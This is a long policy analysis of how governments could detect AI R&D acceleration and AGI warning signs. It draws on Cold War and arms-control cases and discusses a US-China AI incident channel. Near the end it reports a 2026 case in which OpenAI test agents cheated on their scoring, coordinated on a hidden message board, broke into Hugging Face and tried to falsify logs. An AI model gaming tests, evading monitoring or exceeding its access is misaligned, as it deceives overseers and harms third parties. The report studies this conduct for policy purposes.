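In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a rival that only counted Anthropic's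 chips would have missed the change.

A spy with better access could still have been misled. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, but a spy who stole them would have obtained a figure six times as high as METR's estimate.

One reason for the difference is that AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier forum post, put the speed-up at about 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. Suppose coding takes a quarter of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. If AI makes coding 1.6 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.33 times as fast.

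Controlled experiments give cleaner numbers, but only for narrow tasks. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight.

Agents working alone did much worse on a similar problem earlier in the year. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each 1% improvement cost people about $2,500 in working time. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on it. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Both models are now several months out of date.

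Two signs from the same laboratory can also conflict. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. According to 机器之心, METR found that since early 2026 these figures had been improving about 4 to 10 times as fast as before. METR did not find a comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on a broader index of capabilities.

These findings are compatible, because the text-prediction figures leave out the later stages of training, which also make models more capable. But a Chinese analyst who relied on those figures could have told Beijing that a self-improvement loop had begun, while one who relied on the index would have reported a smaller change.

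Forecasts based on such evidence can quickly cause alarm. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on AI research. If the trend held, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and AI might plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Todd may be right that the trend will continue. But an official who treated Anthropic's data and Todd's forecast as two separate warnings would be counting the same evidence twice.

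### Models that outsiders have not seen

Public tests cover only released models, and the best models are often unreleased. Along with his article on compute, Kaplan published scores for three models that Anthropic had built but not released. The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心. But in September the company already had an internal model that scored 181.8, and by November it had one that scored 186.3. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products was at least two months behind. Its best private model led its best public one by 6.9 points, more than twice Fable 5.2's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4. A table of public models could easily put the wrong company first. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, for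 which Anthropic had no score. In addition, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in the form available to the public.

Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures, so outsiders could detect it. But thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once the newer internal models are included. The estimated acceleration also rose, from about 1.7 times in an earlier company document to 1.9 times.

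Companies have reasons for secrecy beyond profit. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative from the public version of its report, which makes its conclusions hard to check. McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The evidence that would best inform a rival government might also help that country's laboratories catch up.

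Restraint is also hard to see. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Officials in Beijing who suspected a trick would have no way to check.

A rival's low test scores are also less reassuring if it might be hiding better models. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Yet many people in Washington still suspect that China has a secret advantage the tests miss. Qian thinks they overreact to selected evidence, for example by treating an ambitious Chinese plan as an achievement. Qian seems right about the mood, but public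 scores can't disprove the suspicion. American officials know that their own companies hold back their best models, so it is natural for them to wonder whether Chinese companies do the same.

### Whether outsiders could see RAND's triggers

RAND's researchers chose two triggers for revising plans: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They did not intend either trigger as proof of AGI, so a false alarm would do relatively little harm.

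Outsiders could probably tell when the first trigger had been met if the system were public, because anyone could give it a long project and inspect the result. They would still have to agree on how often it must succeed. This illustration starts from Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra in September and assumes that the time horizons at 50% and 80% success both double every four months, as on METR's original chart. Astra's successors would then reach 80 hours, or two working weeks for a person, at 50% success in about August 2027 and at 80% success in about autumn 2028. Two governments that accepted the same trigger and data but required different success rates could therefore expect the trigger to be met more than a year apart.

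A company could also meet the trigger in private. Its rivals might notice only indirect signs, such as unusually fast product releases, which could equally come from hiring more engineers.

Automation of AI research is much harder to observe, even from inside a laboratory. If "half of AI research" means half of the code, a laboratory could meet the trigger while people still directed all the work. If it means work done without human help, Anthropic probably had not met the trigger in October, because its staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them. Neither definition counts choosing which experiments to run, which may matter more than writing the code.

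Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. These figures would help if laboratories counted in the same way. Sarma and colleagues also want laboratories to monitor this themselves, because they expect outsiders' guesses from indirect signals to be "far less reliable". The American and Chinese governments would then each depend on reports from the other country's companies for the fact they most wanted to know.

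### How often an alarm would be false

Even a fairly good warning system would produce mostly false alarms if the event it was meant to detect was rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose American intelligence makes 2,000 assessments of Chinese AI projects, and that in 5% of them, or 100, the project is close to AGI. The warning system detects 80% of these, so it raises 80 true alarms. It also raises an alarm in 20% of the other 1,900 assessments, which makes 380 false alarms. Only 80 of the 460 alarms are true, so when there is an alarm, the chance that the project is close to AGI is 17%. If better evidence cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, there would be 95 false alarms, and the chance would rise to 46%.

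An official who hears that the system "detects 80% of real cases" might easily think an alarm is 80% likely to be true. In a crisis, this mistake could lead to serious overreaction.

A stricter alarm, such as one that goes off only at a higher test score, would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real cases unless the evidence improved. The table compares four systems.

| System | Real cases detected | Real cases missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
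|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80 | 20 | 380 | 17% |
| Better evidence | 80 | 20 | 95 | 46% |
| Same evidence as the first, stricter alarm | 40 | 60 | 95 | 30% |
| Same evidence as the first, very strict alarm | 20 | 80 | 19 | 51% |

With the very strict alarm, about half of the warnings would be correct, but officials would get no warning in 80 of the 100 real cases. They would be less likely to overreact but more likely to fail to act when they should. Only better evidence would let them reduce false alarms without missing more real cases, and in 2026 much of the best evidence was inside the laboratories.

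Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signs. In the example, if officials acted only when two independent systems of the sensitive kind both raised an alarm, the warning would have a 46% chance of being true, as good as with the better evidence. But they would miss 36 of the 100 real cases instead of 20. The signs of AGI are also rarely independent. A single new model can set a record on several benchmarks, lengthen the time horizon and move the forecasts, all within a week. Officials who counted each of these as a separate warning would become far more certain than the evidence justified.

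The result also depends heavily on how likely AGI seemed before the alarm. A government whose definition sets a low bar for AGI will expect to find it more often than one whose definition sets a high bar. Suppose one government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project is close to AGI, and another thinks the chance is 1%. After the same alarm from the sensitive system, the first should raise its estimate to 63% and the second to only 4%. After three independent alarms, their estimates would still differ, at 96% and 39%.

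## What past rivalries show about disputed definitions and false alarms

In 1960, American intelligence agencies used much the same evidence to forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles the Soviet Union would have ready to fire by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Historians usually put the actual number at about four.

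### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and a few weeks later the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II. In an internal study, the CIA (1975) dated the "missile gap" controversy to the intelligence estimate that followed, which judged that the Soviet test programme might already be on a "crash" basis.

Analysts had observed a working rocket and then had to guess how many the Soviet Union would build. The first two forecasts in this table come from the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, and the rest come from declassified American documents.

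| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

A 1961 memorandum published by the U.S. State Department traces the error to a belief that the Soviets had been steadily deploying their first ICBM for several years. In fact, that missile, the R-7, was so bulky and slow to fuel that Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for better ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted at the time that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, he admitted years later that the R-7 had been only a "symbolic counterthreat".

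In April 1960 a working group from the armed services and intelligence agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The group had missed a small base at Plesetsk, but it was much closer to the truth than the official estimate issued two months before. The official estimate stayed far too high for more than a year, partly because nobody could prove that such a large country had no other launchers. Spies, intercepted communications and satellite photographs supplied the missing information late in 1961. The September estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision".

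The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That is fair to the analysts of 1957, who had little evidence, but too kind to those of 1960, because by then a group had searched for launch sites and found only one.

The false alarm had lasting effects. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs even though his officials had learned that the gap did not exist. Correcting the false alarm in public may also have made Moscow feel less safe. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was far ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly because this had exposed Soviet weakness, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

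American analysts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet build-up. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers. Analysts could by then count existing launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show whether Soviet leaders had decided to build more.

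The closest match for AI is the period before reconnaissance satellites, when a rival could see a successful missile test, as it can now see a benchmark score, but not how many missiles the other side had. By 1961 better cameras could settle the missile count, but no photograph of a data centre shows what the models inside can do.

### Operation RYAN and the Able Archer exercise

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to look for signs of it. The search was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

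Its instructions are public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, copied them. Moscow told its officers to watch for lights on late in government ministries, unusual numbers of parked cars, and preparations at blood banks. They were also to check whether the price paid to blood donors had risen, although Britain did not pay its donors.

All of these signs have ordinary explanations, such as a late budget or a road accident. Gordievsky said that his colleagues in London did not expect an attack but reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears. A government that sent its embassies a list of AGI indicators could easily end up with the same kind of false confirmation.

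The KGB also fed tens of thousands of facts into a computer model that expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, described the model in a secret 1990 report. Soviet officials regarded 60% as safe, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45%. The figure depended on weights that officials had chosen, even though it looked like a measurement.

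The most disputed episode was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tension was already high. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

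During Able Archer, Soviet forces in East Germany and Poland put some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. American analysts disagreed about why. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. In its 1990 report, the advisory board called this conclusion overconfident and said that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

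Historians still disagree about how close the Able Archer exercise came to causing war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that Soviet intelligence understood the exercise and that RYAN was still being set up in 1983. Nate Jones, who published a documentary history of the exercise in 2016, takes the danger more seriously. Nobody has produced a record of Soviet leaders discussing a nuclear strike in response to Able Archer, which favours Miles on that question. But the Soviet alert was real, and American officials did not understand it at the time.

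Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence officer, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. This may have prevented escalation. The board thought he had acted on instinct, without enough information to know whether the danger was real. If the Soviet Union had been about to attack, the same decision would have been a disastrous failure to act.

### The warnings Israel discounted in 1973

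Israel made that kind of mistake ten years earlier, using a clear threshold. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". It rested on good secret information from inside the Egyptian government, but that information had gone out of date. Late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight for limited aims without waiting for all the weapons he wanted.

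By early October 1973, Israeli officers could see Egyptian and Syrian troops massing near the borders. They also learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving both countries. Military intelligence attributed the Egyptian movements to an exercise and the Syrian ones to fear of an Israeli attack. On 5 October its chief, Eli Zeira, still thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, a few hours after Israel began calling up most of its reserves.

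In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness for an attack that never came. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had called war unlikely, and being right added to his authority. The false alarm made it easier to dismiss the warnings that October, when Zeira again called war unlikely and Egypt and Syria attacked.

Israeli intelligence had agreed on what would make Egypt dangerous, and it interpreted the evidence using that definition. A government convinced that a rival becomes dangerous only when it reaches AGI could make the same mistake and underestimate a lesser system that was very good at breaking into military networks.

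These cases cannot be used to estimate how often false alarms or missed warnings lead to disaster, because they are famous for having gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The many alarms that duty officers correctly ignored left little trace, and few historians would have survived a nuclear war to study its causes. The Soviet, American and Israeli records are also far more open than China's, so these cases provide very little evidence about how officials in Beijing handle an ambiguous warning.

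### How SALT II dealt with a bomber and a "new" missile

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It capped heavy bombers along with missiles, so the negotiators had to decide which aircraft counted. For existing aircraft, they listed two American types, the B-52 and B-1, and two Soviet ones.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to classify the Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. Soviet negotiators said it was a medium-range bomber. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about its range, and some thought it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in the air.

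The two sides left the Backfire out of the treaty's limits. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or otherwise, and would not increase its production rate. He also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. The governments agreed on what the Soviet Union would do with the bomber without settling what kind of bomber it was. Washington and Beijing could likewise handle a disputed AI system through promises about how its owner will use it, without deciding whether it is AGI.

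The negotiators were more exact about missiles. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, so the negotiators specified what counted as new. A missile was new if it used a different kind of propellant, had a different number of stages, or differed from an existing missile by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it could carry).

This precise rule still led to a quarrel. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 missile as its permitted new type, then in 1983 began testing another, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. American officials calculated that the throw-weight had risen by well over 5% and accused Moscow of a violation. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had the wrong figures for the old missile. Both sides accepted the 5% rule but disputed the baseline, which was harder to check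 because the Soviets encoded the radio signals from test flights. A treaty that let each country train one "new" AI model would need similar facts about the old model, which a rival might never have examined.

Another SALT II rule addressed the problem that satellites could photograph a missile silo but not count the warheads inside. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. An AI agreement could similarly treat every copy of a model as dangerous once any copy had shown a dangerous ability in a test. This rule would be cruder for software, because developers can change a model far more easily than engineers can redesign a missile.

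The United States Senate never approved SALT II, largely because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Both governments said they would respect its main limits anyway, but Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. So the treaty's definitions were of some use even though it never took force, as long as both governments wanted the limits.

### A quantity of uranium in place of a definition

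Diplomats have never agreed on when a country becomes "nuclear-capable". The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids the question by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India exploded its first in 1974, so it is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, although it is known to have nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needed a threshold its inspectors could measure. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can apply these figures without judging what a government intends or how good its engineers are.

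In the early 1970s, governments accepted inspections meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material before defining how much that was. Technical advisers supplied the figures later in the decade. Among later critics, the American researchers Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that the figures should be about an eighth as large, because skilled designers could make a bomb with much less material. The International Atomic Energy Agency kept its figures, and inspections continued.

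Iran's case shows how little such a figure can settle. In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. American intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said the threat was imminent and attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The dispute was mainly about Iran's intentions and how quickly it could build a bomb, rather than how much uranium it had.

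Governments could look for an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, and the obvious candidate is computing power. But a fixed compute threshold would go out of date much sooner than the agency's figures, which it could keep for decades because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, decided to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Expert meetings began in Geneva the next year, and the parties set up a formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

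States were choosing definitions of autonomous weapons partly for what those definitions would prohibit. Since 2012, Pentagon policy had defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. Its criteria included that the weapon could not be stopped once started, and that it could learn and develop in ways its makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could call for a ban on using it without giving up much that it was likely to build.

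Negotiators on autonomous weapons spent years debating even the word "lethal." Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the objection that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon itself. The chair's compromise kept the word but added that a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. In October 2025, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* still listed the definition among the main disagreements.

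By December 2025 the experts had a provisional text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It also allows for later changes and for excluding some types of system.

The final session, in September 2026, focused on a few words of the definition. The chair recorded that the description depended on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. This makes it harder for a state to escape the definition by calling an autonomous weapon something else. But the text excluded systems sent against a specific target or group of targets that people had chosen. Ireland's delegate called this a loophole because an operator's judgment becomes more outdated the longer a weapon runs (United Nations, *Group of Governmental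 Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A drone sent after a column of tanks might search for hours and find a different convoy. The same delegate thought it "futile" to seek a watertight definition before negotiations had begun.

The 128 parties adopted the text on 5 September, finally giving the talks a shared definition, though only a "working characterization". It was easier to accept because it was not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* makes clear. Turkey stated for the record that the text was descriptive and created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others weakened widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to the weapons' design, development, predictability and reliability.

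### Whether definitions or political will came first

In November the same countries met to decide what to do with their definition. By then 76 states, including a majority of the treaty's parties, supported negotiating binding rules. But the parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China's delegate asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone and did not say whether the rules should be binding.

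At UN talks on "killer robots", countries agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. On 21 November they gave themselves two years to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes a Brazilian ambassador's complaint that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

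Agreeing on a definition did not change what the main military powers wanted. With SALT II and nuclear inspections, governments wanted limits first and then found workable wording, even where it was rough or left out the hardest case. In Geneva, governments that did not want limits had a strong incentive to keep arguing about words. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest dispute over a definition from stalling, and some delegates were probably doing both.

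The definition may still have helped. The decision to develop rules came only 11 weeks after it. Without the September text, opponents could have said in November that there was nothing yet to regulate. The talks may also have slowly built the will to act, since the number of states that support a treaty has grown.

Autonomous weapons are a closer parallel to AGI than missiles are, because inspectors can't identify them by looking. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets, with no visible change. Autonomous weapons are still much easier to define than AGI, since the question is whether a machine can carry out three particular tasks without a person. Bangladesh's delegate told the September meeting that arms control is rarely "an act of goodwill" and that states limit weapons when this serves their security better than keeping them. By that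 reasoning, Washington and Beijing will settle for a rough definition of AGI once each is willing to accept a limit in order to hold the other to it.

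## Common tests, verification and the US-China incident channel

As their first joint AI project, the United States and China have agreed to build a channel for contacting each other when something goes wrong. This requires little of either government, because a country that reports an accident decides how much to tell. Shared tests would require more, since each side would learn how the other judges its models, and inspections of data centres would require the most.

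### The channel after the Shenzhen meeting

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day Bessent said he also wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

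The two governments announced the channel within a week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct line for serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no date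 for negotiating the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced afterwards. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The leaders' understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions is just as loose. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. In one interview, Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

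The two governments have therefore agreed to have a channel, but they have not published a list of incidents that either must report.

### How the Hugging Face break-in could have looked from Beijing

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can serve as the basis for one.

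OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers, inside environments it had tried to seal off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had found a way to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. As part of that effort, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's security staff had already found agents misusing an internal system. The staff repaired it, cleared the messages and let the tests resume, but the agents then found another way to communicate, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026).

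Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime Hugging Face had tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

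The left and middle columns of this table give the real events. The right column describes a hypothetical case in which the agents broke into a similar platform in China.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How it could have looked from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 July | Agents work together for days, steal credentials and try to falsify logs | A patient operation, much like the work of an intelligence service |
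| 16 July | The victim announces that AI agents did it, but can't name their owner | If the traces led to American computers, the US government would be a suspect |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Possibly an honest admission, possibly a cover story |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report | An American account of an American company |

If Beijing had used an incident channel on 16 July, American officials could have checked with their own agencies and truthfully replied that the government was not involved in the incident. Five days later an American company would have admitted responsibility, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt the next denial.

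A better reply would have been that Washington did not know and was asking its companies. But officials can get answers quickly only if companies must report such incidents to them. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system for reporting serious incidents, probably with its own technical staff.

OpenAI's admission might not have ended the matter either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to read the records. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it", as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports. A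 Chinese investigator would probably not have trusted the analysis more than they did.

Speed is another problem, because leaders in a crisis would have to act long before a full investigation of this kind was finished. The Decoder reports that METR, a research group with two staff members on the team, acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

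The roles could easily be reversed. China's Moonshot AI has reported a similar incident, as have Anthropic and Meta. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government, but China would have had more reason to suspect one.

### Which incidents to report

The Hugging Face case shows the differences between the reporting thresholds that experts have suggested. Triolo's trigger is unauthorised access by an agent, so it would have covered such a break-in at a Chinese platform immediately. Kyle Chan's standard of serious harm probably would not have covered it. The American proposal covered threats to national security, so whether it applied might have depended on who was behind the intrusion, which nobody outside OpenAI could tell until 21 July.

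Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The difference matters to a government deciding how to respond, but a victim often can't tell which has happened in the first few days. A rule that required reports of only one kind would therefore be hard to apply when it was most needed.

A more practical rule would rely on facts that can be observed early. For example, it could require a government to send a notice when an agent from its country has entered a computer in the other country without permission and the agent's operators cannot confirm that they have stopped it. The first message could be two sentences long, with an explanation to follow. The victim's government should also be able to ask questions through the channel and get prompt answers, because the victim may discover the break-in first, as Hugging Face did.

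A low threshold would produce a lot of messages. If American agents made 500 unauthorised entries into Chinese systems a year and only five were serious (both numbers are invented), Beijing would receive about ten notices a week, and officials there would soon stop paying attention. The two governments could avoid this by exchanging a routine list every month and keeping urgent calls for agents that were still active or had reached something like a hospital or power grid. If an agent reached a nuclear command system, Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly.

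Each government would have reasons not to report an incident. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so Beijing would have learned from an honest report that OpenAI had an unreleased model with considerable skill at hacking. A government that reports an incident also invites blame for it. Bessent said that the break-in was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". That position helps diplomats because it separates the company from the government, but Washington might be less willing to accept the same explanation from Beijing about a Chinese company.

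A government would still gain by reporting an intrusion that the victim was likely to discover anyway, because admitting to an accident is less dangerous than being suspected of an attack. It would have much less reason to report intrusions the victim would never notice, and those may reveal the most about a laboratory's abilities.

A channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship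 can bear. A line that carried short factual messages between technical staff might be easier to keep open than one that needed two ministers to be willing to talk.

### Sharing tests

Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would show each government how the other's testers work, but not what any model scored. It would still have some value, because test set-ups can affect scores. OpenAI's models got very different results on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the set-up, and two governments that used the same one could at least rule it out as the reason their scores differed.

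Several national AI institutes have already tested models together. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin.

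China was not among the founding members. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The testers with the most practice in reconciling results across borders have therefore gained that practice without China, the country whose results the US government doubts most. Inviting Chinese testers to repeat one published exercise would be a low-risk way to start, because the models in it are already public and neither country would have to reveal secrets.

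The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including two American and two Chinese scientists, who all serve as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises existing research on civilian uses of AI and does not test secret models. It could establish what both countries' scientists accept about a public warning sign, such as how long a task AI can complete alone, but it could not tell Washington what a Chinese laboratory was keeping secret.

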